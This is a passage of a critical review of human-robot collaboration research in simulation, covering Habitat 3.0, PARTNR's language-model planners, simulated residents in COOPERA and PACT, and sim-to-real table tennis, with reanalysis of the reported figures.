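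A collision rate also depends on how long the robot spends near the person, so a robot that loses the person early can have a low rate. Scofano and colleagues' policy collided more often than the original one (57 per cent against 48) largely because it followed the avatar for longer. When they ended each episode after 400 steps of following, the rates were 39 and 38 per cent.

Real sensors would probably make matters worse. Scofano and colleagues added errors to the depth images and the person detector, then trained their policy a little further to adapt it to these errors. Full success still fell from 43 to 25 per cent.

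### Tidying with one partner or several

The tidying task builds on *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023), which trained simulated robots to share household chores with unfamiliar partners. In the Habitat 3.0 version, the robot and the avatar must move two objects to specified places. The robot receives the locations of both objects and their destinations, along with the avatar's distance and direction, but not what the avatar is doing or intends to do.

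The robot's policy has two layers. The upper layer chooses a skill, such as "go to the fridge" or "pick up the apple", and the lower layer carries it out. The upper layer can also choose a small movement forwards or backwards, or a small turn left or right. During training, the lower layer consists of oracle skills, which means that the robot navigates with a perfect map and objects move into its gripper instantly.

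If the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the avatar while carrying out a skill, the program stops the skill and the upper layer chooses again. The robot backs out of a corridor to let the avatar pass, which Puig and colleagues describe as emergent behaviour. The policy learned to back away, but the researchers wrote the rule that gives it the chance to do so.

Moving slightly to get out of the avatar's way makes the robot safer but less productive. Without these small movements, one of the policies succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes instead of 78 because it saved time. But it also collided with the avatar in 32 per cent of episodes instead of 12, so ranking by success alone would favour the more dangerous version.

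Puig and colleagues trained this kind of policy with six different sets of partners. One set had a single partner that learned alongside the robot. Four had between one and four scripted partners, each with a fixed habit:

- With one partner, the avatar always moves the same object.
- With two, each partner is responsible for a different object.
- The set of three adds a partner that moves both objects.
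- The set of four adds one that does nothing.

The last set had eight learning partners that started from different random settings. This is population training, as in Overcooked, though the robot works with only one partner at a time.

The researchers then tested every policy with the same ten partners in unfamiliar houses. Six of the partners had learned their behavior and four followed scripts. About two-thirds of the partners were new to each policy.

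| Trained with | Success with training partners | Success with the ten test partners |
|---|---|---|
| One learning partner | 98.5% | 50.9% |
| One scripted partner | 91.2% | 50.4% |
| Two scripted partners | 66.9% | 70.2% |
| Three scripted partners | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Four scripted partners | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| Eight learning partners | 92.2% | 48.5% |

The policy that scored best with its training partners saw its success rate fall by almost half with the test partners. It had settled on a division of labour, like the self-play cooks who always go clockwise, and if its partner went for the same object, nobody fetched the other one. Success therefore varied widely between partners around the average of 50.9 per cent. The pattern was even clearer when the robot had trained with one scripted partner, since it succeeded nearly always with some test partners and nearly never with others.

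Training the robot with more partners did not help when the partners were too alike. The eight learning partners started from different random settings but ended up with similar habits, and the robot trained with them did no better with the test partners than robots trained with one. Training with two scripted partners that had different habits worked better than training with the eight learned ones. But the scripts differ only in which objects the partner moves, and none includes a person who changes plans partway through. Puig and colleagues suggest varying other things as well, such as walking speed.

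### Taking away the oracle skills

All these results are for a robot that never drops anything or loses its way. Puig and colleagues then replaced the oracle skills with learned ones, which rely on the robot's own cameras and sensors, and left the upper layer unchanged. The success rate of the policy trained with three scripted partners fell from 77.8 to 42.0 per cent with those partners, and from 71.8 to 21.4 per cent with the ten test partners.

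Small errors multiply here, as they would for a real robot. To put away one object, the robot has to go to it, pick it up, carry it to the right place and put it down. Each learned skill reached about 90 per cent success in its own training. If the failures are independent, all four steps succeed 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent of the time, which would bring 77.8 per cent down to about 51. The measured result was lower still, perhaps because the upper layer was trained without skill failures and had not learned how to respond to them. Puig and colleagues expect that training it with the learned skills would recover some of the loss, but they did not try this.

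With the learned skills, the robot moved 12 per cent of the objects, compared with 48 per cent before, and the pair took about a quarter longer than the avatar working alone. Even these skills don't include grasping; the simulator moves an object into the gripper once it is within 15 centimetres.

Replacing the robot's skills lowered its score with its training partners by 36 percentage points, while replacing the partners lowered it by only six. This shows that a good score for coordination can depend on physical skills that never fail. It does not show that the physical gap is generally wider than the human-model gap, because programmers had prepared this policy for different partners but not for failed skills.

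### Thirty people at a keyboard

Puig and colleagues then asked 30 people to steer the avatar with a keyboard and mouse. Each person did ten episodes alone, ten with the robot that had trained with one learning partner, and ten with the robot that had trained with three scripted partners. The order varied between people to balance the effect of practice.

The main measure was relative efficiency, which compares the time one person needs alone with the time the team needs:

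relative efficiency = 100% × solo steps / team steps

Puig and colleagues explain that a team scores 200 per cent if it finishes in half the steps the person needs alone, and that a score below 100 per cent means the robot slowed the person down. But their printed formula divides by the larger of the team's steps and the maximum allowed steps. Since a team can never use more than the maximum, the formula would always divide by the maximum and ignore the team's speed. If a person needs 1,000 steps alone, the team needs 500 and the limit is 1,500, the score is 200 per cent by their explanation but 67 per cent by the printed formula. This is probably a misprint, since dividing by the smaller of the two numbers would fix it.

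People needed an average of 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the robot trained with one partner and 1,015 with the robot trained with three. Working with the robots therefore reduced the number of steps by 25 and 19 per cent, which corresponds to relative efficiencies of 134 and 123 per cent. Both reductions were statistically significant, and the teams completed the task in every episode.

These figures were averages over different episodes, because a person who repeats an episode already knows where everything is. Puig and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for differences between people and between houses.

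The robots in this study very likely had oracle skills, since they moved 36 and 44 per cent of the objects, far more than the 12 per cent moved by a robot with learned skills. If they did, the savings were measured with a robot that picks things up instantly and a person who picks things up by pressing a key.

A slower robot could make the pair slower than the person working alone. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to put away an object, so she needs 40 seconds to put away two. If the robot is equally fast and each puts away one object, they finish in 20 seconds and relative efficiency is 200 per cent. If the robot takes 60 seconds to put away its object and the person waits for it, relative efficiency is 67 per cent.

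### Did the automated test predict the order?

Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests with simulated partners can indicate how policies will rank with real people. They tested two policies both ways, with these results:

| Measure | One learning partner: simulated | Three scripted partners: simulated | One learning partner: people | Three scripted partners: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
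| Success | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Objects moved by the robot | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Episodes with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The two policies ranked in the same order in both tests on relative efficiency and on the robot's share of the work. But with only two policies, the rankings on any one measure have a 50% chance of matching by luck.

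The evidence on efficiency is weak even for these two. In the test with people, the difference of 78 steps was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). In the automated test, the policies' efficiency differed by four percentage points, but the standard deviation for the policy trained with one partner was 34 points. Neither test clearly shows which policy is faster, so neither does much to confirm the other.

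The automated test matched the results with people better on the robot's share of the work. The two policies differed by eight points in both settings, and their 95 per cent intervals with people do not overlap. Tests with simulated partners may well be a good way to predict how much a robot will try to do.

The automated test mispredicted success rates, separating the policies by 21 points when they did equally well with people. Choosing a robot by its success rate in that test would have meant picking the one trained with three partners, which was, if anything, slightly slower with people. The policies' ranking on collisions also changed, although the difference with people is too small to mean anything.

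People made up for the robot's inflexibility by working out which object it was going for and taking the other one, or by stepping aside to let it pass. The scripted and learned partners could not do this, just as the cloned cooks in Overcooked could not learn to keep out of a self-play agent's way. Puig and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated partners do not accurately capture how people and robots interact.

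How well people can compensate for an inflexible policy probably depends on the task. With two objects, a person can glance at the robot once and see what is left to do. With 20 objects, or a robot that pauses for no visible reason, the person would have to keep watching it, and the inflexible policy might fall behind again. The study measured steps, collisions and shares of the work, but not the effort of watching the robot.

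A stronger test would have had people work with all six policies. A random ranking of six policies would match the simulated ranking only one time in 720, and the middle of the ranking would have shown whether the simulated partners could distinguish policies that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

### From the simulator to real houses

Meta planned to move the trained models onto physical robots, and release notes for habitat-lab, the platform's code library, list changes to the simulated Spot for that purpose, including code for following people. But there appears to be no published test of the 2023 following or tidying policies on a physical robot with people. The most comparable result in Meta's announcement comes from HomeRobot, a separate project in which a robot working alone had to find an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Its basic policies succeeded 20 per cent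 of the time in the physical world.

Work on following people has progressed further towards real settings than work on tidying. The model in *TrackVLA* learned from 855,000 examples of expert following in the simulator based on Habitat 3.0, and from an equal number of examples of recognising people and objects, many of them taken from pictures and videos made outside the simulator. Wang and colleagues then ran it in real surroundings and report that it kept track of people despite crowds and obstructions. Its successor, *TrackVLA++* (2025), used a million examples from Habitat 3.0, with the position, height and viewing angle of the cameras varied at random, and also reports good tracking in the real world.

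These results suggest that a robot can learn to follow real people by training with simulated ones, at least with real images to help it recognise people. They are much weaker evidence about joint action, because a person being followed has her own goal, doesn't have to divide any work with the robot, and can ignore it as long as it keeps its distance.

Sacco and colleagues later extended the platform, still in simulation, to houses with several residents, where the robot has to find one particular person. The original type of policy found and followed the right person in 14 per cent of episodes, compared with 40 per cent when there was a single resident. A new policy that could ask other residents for directions succeeded in 24 per cent when they answered with exact coordinates.

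Sacco and colleagues also trained a version on sentences that a language model had written from the coordinates, such as "about 4 m in front of me and slightly to my right". Twenty people gave vaguer directions, such as "I met him 10 seconds ago." To test whether the vagueness mattered, the researchers paused the simulation in 100 episodes whenever the robot asked for help and let a person answer. The robot succeeded in 23 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent with the generated sentences. Training on unrealistically precise directions did no harm in this case, perhaps because the robot only needed a rough idea of where to look. Software still controlled the residents' bodies, and the researchers note that a physical robot would also have to recognise who is who, which the simulator does for it.

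Other groups still use the avatars as a standard test. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (November 2026) evaluates its method on Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 804 scenes and 100 avatars. According to prehub's *habitat lab*, a directory entry that reproduces the project's description, Meta's teams no longer officially develop or maintain the code beyond version 0.3.4 and invite others to continue independently. Before then, Meta had used the same simulator for PARTNR, in which language models plan the robot's share of much longer household tasks.

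## PARTNR: language-model robots and simulated residents

In PARTNR, the robot and its partner receive an instruction in ordinary English and have to search the house for the objects, whereas the robot in Habitat 3.0 was given the locations of both objects at the start. The robot's planner is a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) tested these planners with simulated partners and then with 129 people.

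### Generating 100,000 tasks

Nobody could write 100,000 different chores by hand in a reasonable time, so Chang and colleagues used language models for most of the work:

1. A program lists the rooms, furniture and available objects in a simulated house. From this list, a language model writes chores and the starting positions of the objects.
2. The simulator filters out impossible chores, such as clearing the living room of a house that has none, or folding clothes, which the simulator does not support.
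3. People correct the remaining chores and make them more varied, because the model tends to reuse the same few objects and rooms. This produces 1,000 reliable chores.
4. The model adapts these chores to other houses. Clearing dishes from the living room may become clearing toys from the bedroom.

The researchers discarded or edited about 90 per cent of the chores from the first step, but only about 10 per cent of the adapted ones.

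For each chore, a second language model wrote a short program that checks whether the pair has completed it. Half of these checks were correct at first, and 92 per cent were once the model was also given a corrected check for a similar chore. About 90 per cent of the instructions were sound, so roughly 0.90 × 0.92 = 83 per cent of the 100,000 tasks have both a sound instruction and a correct check. People reviewed all the tasks used for testing, 1,000 in a validation set and 1,000 in a test set.

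In one example, the pair has to put the toys in the toy box and "after that, set the plants on the shelf next to each other". Chang and colleagues turn this into five propositions, which are statements that have to become true:

| | Proposition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The toy fire engine is in the toy box |
| 2 | The toy food is in the toy box |
| 3 | The first plant is on one of the room's two shelves |
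| 4 | The second plant is on one of the room's two shelves |
| 5 | The plants are next to each other |

The check tests proposition 5 only while 3 and 4 are both true, so plants that stand together on the floor do not count. An ordering constraint requires 1 and 2 to come true before 3, 4 and 5. A final constraint requires all five to be true at the end, so the pair fails if either partner takes a toy back out of the box.

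If the toys are in the box and both plants are on a shelf but a metre apart, four of the five propositions are true, because "next to" means within 50 centimetres. The task is then 80 per cent complete but does not count as a success. It also fails if a plant reaches the shelf before the second toy reaches the box, even if every object ends up in the right place.

There are four types of task:

| Type | Example |
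|---|---|
| Constraint-free | Move all the dirty plates to the sink |
| Spatial | Put the books next to each other on the shelf |
| Temporal | Take the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates |
| Heterogeneous | Wash the dishes and then put them away, although only the person can wash |

A task can belong to several types. The one with the toys and plants is both spatial and temporal.

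### From 73 to 30 per cent

The robot's software has the same two layers as in Habitat 3.0, but a language model now chooses the skills. The model receives a text description of the house and the objects found so far, and a list of earlier actions. It writes a line of reasoning before each choice. In the main tests, the planner was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (70B). The same model also controlled the simulated human partner, which had a few extra actions such as washing and filling. Neither agent could see the other's plans.

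With oracle skills, this pair completed 73 per cent of the validation tasks. It managed 82 per cent of the constraint-free and spatial tasks, 66 per cent of the heterogeneous ones and 60 per cent of the temporal ones. Chang and colleagues then removed the robot's advantages one at a time:

| Skills | Description of the house | Success | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Taken from the simulator | 73% | 3,295 |
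| Learned | Taken from the simulator | 57% | 6,495 |
| Learned | Built from the agents' cameras | 30% | 12,491 |

The first drop came from skills that sometimes fail. The planner often did not recover when the robot failed to pick something up or searched a room incompletely. The second came from mistakes in perception, such as labelling a shelf as a table or assigning a table to the wrong room, which the planner acted on as if they were correct. The 30 per cent figure is uncertain by a few points, because the paper reports 25 per cent elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up.

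A physical robot would probably do even worse, because the learned skills again leave out grasping. However, the language model did not cause every failure. A hand-written program that had access to the checks and the location of everything succeeded in only 84 per cent of the tasks.

### Why 30 and 93 per cent are not comparable

On their project page, Chang and colleagues compare this 30 per cent with the 93 per cent of tasks that people solve. But the people saw the house on a screen and steered an avatar with a keyboard and mouse, so they didn't depend on a robot's object detector or on learned arm movements. The planner's 73 per cent with oracle skills is a closer comparison to the human result.

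Even that comparison favours people. They had up to three tries at each task, and after a failed try the program explained what had gone wrong. The researchers kept the successful try, or the most complete one if all three failed. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a first-try rate of 59 per cent would be enough to reach 93 per cent after three. Real tries are not independent, so 59 per cent is not an estimate of people's first-try rate, but it shows how much the extra tries could matter. Chang and colleagues also removed tasks that nobody had solved in six tries, three by people working alone and three by pairs. This is a reasonable way to remove impossible tasks, but it may also have removed some that were merely hard for people.

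The 30 per cent score also comes from two language-model agents, one playing the robot and one the person, so it does not show how often a real person would succeed with such a robot.

### The study with 129 people

Chang and colleagues tested that separately with 129 non-experts from the United States, who took part through a web browser after a training video and several practice tasks. Some worked alone, and some worked in pairs, with one person steering the avatar and the other the robot. Others worked with a robot controlled by one of two language models.

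The first model was the 70B planner. The second was a smaller version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 15,889 successful robot actions from the larger planner's runs. All the teams succeeded about equally often, in 91 to 93 per cent of the validation tasks and 85 to 89 per cent of the test tasks. They differed much more in speed:

| Team | Steps, validation tasks | Steps, test tasks | Robot's share of the work (validation, test) |
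|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | 3,938 | – |
| Two people | 2,370 | 2,668 | 59%, 60% |
| Person and 70B robot | 4,268 | 4,080 | 16%, 12% |
| Person and fine-tuned robot | 3,443 | 3,403 | 26%, 26% |

On the validation tasks, a second person reduced the number of steps by 22 per cent. The 70B robot increased it by 40 per cent and the fine-tuned robot by 13 per cent, even though both robots did some of the work.

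Chang and colleagues write that the test tasks showed the same effect, but in their figures people who worked with the fine-tuned robot needed 14 per cent fewer steps on these tasks than people who worked alone. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the difference is about four times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. People working alone needed far more steps on the test tasks than on the validation tasks, while those with the fine-tuned robot needed about the same number on both. Perhaps the robot is more useful when a task is hard for one person. The common summary that language-model robots slow people down is therefore true of the fine-tuned robot only on the validation tasks.

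Meta's *Advancing machine intelligence through human-centered research* (2025) reported that the fine-tuned planner makes people 24 per cent more efficient. That figure matches the ratio of 4,268 to 3,443 steps, which compares the two robots. It does not mean that people were 24 per cent faster with the robot than without it.

### Slow answers and poor coordination

A robot can delay people by planning slowly or by choosing the wrong tasks. In the automated tests, the 70B planner averaged 4.55 seconds per decision because it generated about 52 tokens (short pieces of text) at 11.43 per second. The fine-tuned planner took 0.53 seconds.

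The automated scores don't include this delay because they count simulator steps, and the simulated partner does nothing while a model computes. A real person would keep moving or stand waiting. On the validation tasks, the two planners needed similar numbers of steps with a simulated partner (3,295 and 3,229), although one was 8.6 times faster than the other.

By a rough calculation, delay could account for the whole difference between the two robots when they worked with people. In the automated tests, the 70B planner made about 15 decisions per task and the fine-tuned one about 13, totaling 69 and 7 seconds of computing. Tasks took people three to five minutes on average, or roughly 11 to 18 steps a second. At that rate, the extra 62 seconds amount to 680 to 1,140 steps, and the measured difference was 825. This probably overstates the effect of delay, because a person can keep working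 while the robot stands still. The 70B model also ran on four processors instead of two in the human study, so it may have run faster.

But delay doesn't explain everything. In the automated tests, where delay carried no penalty, two agents with separate planners needed 3,295 steps, one agent alone needed 2,519, and a single model controlling both agents needed 2,298. With separate planners, 21 per cent of successful actions contributed nothing to the task, compared with 5 per cent for one agent alone. The agents repeated each other's work and sometimes undid it. Two separate planners needed more steps than one even when they knew the position of every object from the start (1,916 against 1,590), so searching was not the only problem.

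With real people, wasted actions are a less convincing explanation. They made up 12 or 13 per cent of all actions in teams with a robot and 15 per cent in teams of two people, which were the fastest. On the validation tasks, people with the fine-tuned robot picked up their first object sooner than people working alone but finished later, so they must have lost the time after that, perhaps by waiting for the robot or checking its work.

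The planners in this study differed in size and training as well as speed. Researchers could separate the two causes by running one planner with several artificial delays.

Still, the results show that relying on a simulated test that ignores delay can lead to the wrong choice of robot. With a simulated partner, the 70B planner succeeded in 63 per cent of the test tasks, against 51 per cent for the fine-tuned one, and took slightly fewer steps. With people, both succeeded in 87 per cent of the tasks, but the fine-tuned robot's teams needed 677 fewer steps.

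### Why the Habitat 3.0 robots saved time

In the earlier study with 30 people, both robots reduced the number of steps. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Habitat 3.0 | PARTNR |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put away two objects | Make 4.7 propositions true on average, sometimes in a fixed order |
| Planner | Small network trained by trial and error with simulated partners | Language model |
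| Information | Positions of the objects and their destinations | Layout of the house; the team has to find the objects |
| Delay per decision | Probably too short to notice | About 0.5 or 4.6 seconds in automated tests |
| Steps compared with one person | 19 to 25% fewer | 13 and 40% more on the validation tasks; 14% fewer and 4% more on the test tasks |

The comparison involves too many differences to conclude that networks trained by trial and error make better partners than language models. The most important difference may be what the team knew at the start. People could easily work around the robot when there were two objects in known places. When the objects are hidden, a person has to know which rooms the robot has already searched and whether it missed anything there. People in the PARTNR study could see the robot's view in a small window, but they had to take their attention off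 their own view to watch it.

### Newer planners

Language models have improved a lot since 2024. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on PARTNR. With separate planners and hidden objects, o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded on 77% of tasks, and GPT-4o succeeded on 73%.

Li and colleagues define success rate as the share of individual decisions that succeed, whereas PARTNR defines it as the share of tasks. Li and colleagues appear to have measured tasks too, because if each task counts as 0 or 1 and the average is 0.77, the standard deviation would be √(0.77 × 0.23) = 0.42, and they report 0.4. The difference between the models is also uncertain, because each ran for ten hours instead of completing a fixed number of tasks. At the 36 minutes per task that Chang and colleagues report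 for the 70B planner, ten hours would cover only about 17 tasks.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer results from a larger study, which ran four planners on all 1,000 validation tasks. It kept the oracle skills and perfect perception but made the tasks harder by limiting each agent to its own view. In the original set-up, the robot also received whatever the simulated human saw. Even so, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 82.3 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 80.4 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for a compressed version of the old 70B model.

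Szlatincsán and colleagues then varied what the agents knew. When each agent could see what its partner was doing in the same room, DeepSeek's success rose to 83.6 per cent, about the level of the hand-written program that could read the checks, and unnecessary work fell from 38 to 28 per cent. Letting the agents instead pool what they knew about the objects whenever they met hardly changed success, but tasks took about a quarter fewer steps with both newer models.

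When the planner had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the agents acted on wrong guesses and left jobs undone because they expected the partner to do them. The two Llama planners predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time, even when they knew where everything was. Anticipation had helped the screwdriver robot described earlier, but that robot only had to predict one hand movement.

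In most runs, the robot also finished first and left the simulated human to work alone. Only the human could wash or fill things, and those jobs usually come after carrying. A robot can therefore complete more than half of the jobs and still leave its partner to finish the task alone.

*LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) let agents in PARTNR send each other messages and had the planners work out rules from their own failures. In one failed run, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on the table but never picked any up itself. The resulting rules include waiting for the partner and talking only when necessary. After fine-tuning on successful runs that followed the rules, four open models improved by an average of 4.5 per cent over the best earlier method with messages.

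Better planning can also take longer. In a different simulated robot task, *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in every trial but needed 30 to 150 seconds per request. Fifteen decisions at 30 seconds each would take seven and a half minutes, longer than people needed for a whole PARTNR task. Smaller and newer models can be much faster, but a success rate measured in simulator steps does not show whether they are fast enough.

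The studies by Li and colleagues and by Szlatincsán and colleagues both kept the oracle skills and the simulated partner. Their results show that planning has improved, but they don't show how far the 30 per cent would rise with current models, or whether people would now finish sooner with the robot than without it.

### Physical robots

Meta also announced that it had run the fine-tuned planner on a physical Spot working alongside people, with a mixed-reality display that showed what the robot was planning. heise online's *Meta Partnr* describes Spot walking through Meta's Paris office and tidying up. Neither account gives a number of trials or a success rate, and no published trial appears to report them. The demonstration shows that the software can control a real Spot, but not how often it succeeds or whether it saves people time.

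Other groups have tested language-model planners on physical robots, using different tasks. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) tested a robot that negotiates with a person over who does each step. The robot succeeded in 78 per cent of trials on average over three real tasks, compared with 28 per cent for a simpler language-model robot, but the person often had to do more. In one of the longer tasks, the person worked for 197 seconds with the negotiating robot and 21 seconds with the simpler one, which never completed the task. The improvement seems to come partly from asking for help at the right time. A robot can learn to do this well only if its simulated partner accepts and refuses requests as real people would.

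Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration*, let non-expert occupants of a building use a team of robots freely for three months. Several language models shared the planning. One checked each plan before the robots acted, and another diagnosed failures. If a robot could not do a step, such as operating a printer, the system asked a nearby person to do it. Sun and colleagues report better task success and collaboration. The study cannot confirm PARTNR's results, because its robots relied on central planning while PARTNR used separate planners. It does test language-model planning with people who have their own work to do.

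### Residents with personalities and routines

The simulated human in PARTNR has no habits or preferences. It is the same kind of planner as the robot, with a slightly different prompt and a few extra actions. *COOPERA* uses language models to build more distinctive residents, as follows:

1. A language model reads an artificial conversation and writes a profile of one of the speakers, with a job, preferences and usual activities. It also scores the person on five broad personality traits, such as extroversion.
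2. At the start of each simulated hour between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., the model uses the profile, the contents of the house and the resident's activities so far that day to write an intention, such as setting the dinner table.
3. The model divides the intention into three or five smaller tasks. It then goes over them twice to correct anything that conflicts with the profile, the earlier activities or the objects in the house.
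4. The simulator acts out each task with recorded human movements, such as walking, reaching or sitting down.

By evening, the day's record is too long for the model to use well, so a program selects a few entries. It multiplies each entry's relevance to the current situation by a recency factor that shrinks with time. If the factor falls by 5 per cent an hour, an entry from four hours ago with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.95⁴ × 0.9 = 0.73. An entry from one hour ago with a relevance of 0.7 scores 0.67, so the program ranks the older one higher.

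The robot watches a video of the resident's first task and has to infer the rest without being given her profile or intention. If she puts a plate on the dinner table, for example, it might bring the glasses. At the end of the day, the resident gives feedback, which the robot uses to update its own description of her.

In *COOPERA*, a classifier identified the simulated residents from their intentions with 99.5 per cent accuracy and from their tasks with 83 per cent. In user studies, people scored 76 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 71 per cent on a matching exercise. These results suggest that the residents differ from one another and mostly behave in line with their profiles, but they do not show that the residents are realistic. Real people may be harder to tell apart because so much of their day is the same.

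### A robot that asks

The robot in *COOPERA* has to guess even when it knows almost nothing about the resident. *PACT* uses the same kind of resident but lets the robot ask her questions. Each hour, the robot estimates what she intends and decides whether to ask about it, then estimates which task she needs help with and decides whether to ask about that. The number of questions is limited, so it can't ask every time.

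To balance good help against too many questions, *PACT* uses a score called clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Suppose a robot that never asks questions gives the right help 60 per cent of the time, for a utility of 0.60. If it asks one question every four steps and its accuracy rises to 80 per cent, its utility rises to 0.80 / 1.25 = 0.64. If it asks at every step and is always right, its utility is 1 / 2 = 0.50, lower than if it had never asked. In the experiments, robots that could ask questions generally had higher accuracy and utility than those that could not.

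The formula penalizes every question equally. In a real house, a question during a phone call is more annoying than one over breakfast, and a mistake with a half-full cup matters less than throwing away a letter. The simulated resident also answers every question, whereas a real resident might ignore the robot or say "whatever you like".

### Realistic intentions and behaviour with a robot

Both projects checked their simulated residents' intentions against ones that real people had recorded. This is useful because a robot would learn the wrong habits if simulated people never cooked or always exercised at noon.

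But a diary of intentions is little evidence of how someone behaves once a robot starts helping. Two people might both plan to set the table at six, but if the robot brings the wrong plates, one might put them back without comment and the other might send the robot out of the kitchen and never ask it again. The residents in *COOPERA* are unlikely to become less willing to accept help after a day when the robot was useless, because the program clears their record of activities every morning and generates new intentions from the profile, the house and what they have done since.

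PARTNR provides some evidence of how much this can matter. The simulated and real partners had the same intention because they received the same instruction, so a comparison of intentions would have found no difference between them. But with the 70B planner, the robot did about 60 per cent of the work with a simulated partner and 16 per cent with a real person. Some of this difference comes from the delay, which affected only the real people, and some from people being quicker and better at the task.

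Researchers could better check a simulated resident by testing it and real people in the same house with the same robots, including one that is slow or makes mistakes. They could then compare how long each waits before taking over a job, how often each answers questions, and how much each leaves to the robot on the third day compared with the first.

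## Table tennis: alternating between simulation and real players

The household studies trained robots with simulated partners that were not updated to reflect how real people behaved. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) corrected the simulated partner several times during training, using recordings of people playing table tennis with the physical robot. The person and the robot cooperated to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, so each had to send back balls that the other could return.

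### Building a simulated player

The simulated player should hit balls as people do in a rally with this particular robot. But people can only rally with a robot that already returns the ball, and the robot needs a simulated player to learn how. Two members of the team, Singh and Graesser (2022), in *Table Tennis*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their way out was to start with a poor human model and improve it in rounds:

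1. A person hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing, and cameras record the balls' paths.
2. A program summarises these balls in 16 numbers, which serve as the human model.
3. The robot's policy trains in simulation, returning balls that fit the model.
4. The policy moves to the real robot, an industrial arm on two sliding tracks. Fine-tuning continues there while the person plays with it.
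5. The program adds the balls the person hit in these rallies to the earlier recordings and calculates the 16 numbers again.
6. The fine-tuned policy returns to simulation and trains with the new model, and the cycle repeats. Each policy went through three rounds of simulation and three of real play.

To get the 16 numbers, the program first works out how each recorded ball started. It looks for the starting position and velocity that bring a calculated path as close as possible to the recorded one. The calculation uses gravity and air resistance:

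acceleration = g − 0.14 |v| v

Here g is gravity and v is the ball's velocity in metres per second. At 6 metres a second, air resistance is about half as strong as gravity. The program then discards outliers and keeps only the lowest and highest remaining values of each quantity. Position and velocity have three components each and the landing point has two, which makes eight ranges, or 16 numbers. The simulator picks each new ball at random from within these ranges.

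This simulated player has no body and doesn't react to anything the robot does. Even so, its balls changed a great deal once the recordings included real rallies, as the figures for one of the players show:

| | Without the robot | After one round of play | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest sideways speed | 1.50 m/s | 3.40 m/s | 3.45 m/s |
| Slowest forward speed | 4.44 m/s | 3.33 m/s | 2.96 m/s |
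| Width of the landing area | 0.77 m | 0.94 m | 1.39 m |

The researchers had asked people to aim at one side of the table, which is 1.525 metres wide. When playing alone, this player kept the balls within half of that width. In rallies with the robot, the player's shots landed almost anywhere, presumably because the robot's returns were often awkward to reach.

Abeyruwan and colleagues took the smaller changes in the second round as a sign that three rounds were enough. That is reasonable, but the recordings accumulate, so the ranges can widen but will rarely shrink. Later rounds would tend to change the ranges less even if people kept changing how they played.

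### Millions of simulated balls, thousands of real ones

In simulation, each attempt consists of one ball and one return, so the policy never plays a rally. Most of the reward is for landing the ball near the middle of the person's side, with extra reward for clearing the net at a suitable height. The policy learns to send back easy balls because the researchers wrote that into the reward. The researchers assume that a robot able to return every ball a person might hit can also keep a rally going.

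The learning algorithm, Blackbox Gradient Sensing, makes small random changes to the policy's network. It tries each change and its opposite on several balls, then adjusts the network using the changes whose two scores differ most. The researchers also tried three better-known algorithms, but only Blackbox Gradient Sensing worked well on the physical robot.

Their settings imply that each update in simulation used 6,000 balls, so the first round's 30,000 to 45,000 updates used 180 to 270 million balls. The 200 updates on the real robot used about 6,000 balls in total, over roughly six hours of play.

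### Why the simulator had to include delay

A simulator can give a policy the ball's exact position at each moment. On the real robot, the ball's position was about 40 milliseconds old when the policy received it, and the arm took about another 71 milliseconds to carry out a command. A ball moving at 6 metres a second travels 67 centimetres during the combined delay, more than four times the width of a racket. A policy trained without delay would swing at a place the ball had already left.

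Abeyruwan and colleagues measured five such delays and added them to the simulator, varying them slightly from ball to ball. When they left the delays out, the policies failed completely on the real robot.

D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Table Tennis*, measured this effect on the same system, with a machine throwing the balls. The robot earned one point for hitting a ball and another for landing it on the far side. Policies trained with the measured delays averaged 1.83 points out of 2, and those trained with half the delay averaged 1.33. Policies trained with 0, 20 or 150 per cent of the measured delay did very poorly, so engineers cannot just add extra delay to be safe.

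All the policies in this comparison had earned more than 97.5 per cent of the possible reward in simulation, so it was impossible to tell from their simulated scores which would fail on the real robot. One policy trained without simulated delay even scored 1.54 on the real robot, and a team that had trained only that policy might have concluded that delay hardly matters.

### Five players, four of them authors

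Five non-professional players each trained their own set of policies, and four of them had co-written the study. Training and testing took about 20 hours per person. The study mainly compared the full method with a one-round baseline, which trained in simulation with only the first human model and then had the same amount of fine-tuning with the person as the full method.

The players tested the policies in random order without being told which was which, but an author might still have recognised some of them by their style of play. The fifth player's results were similar to those of the other beginner-level and intermediate players, which is somewhat reassuring.

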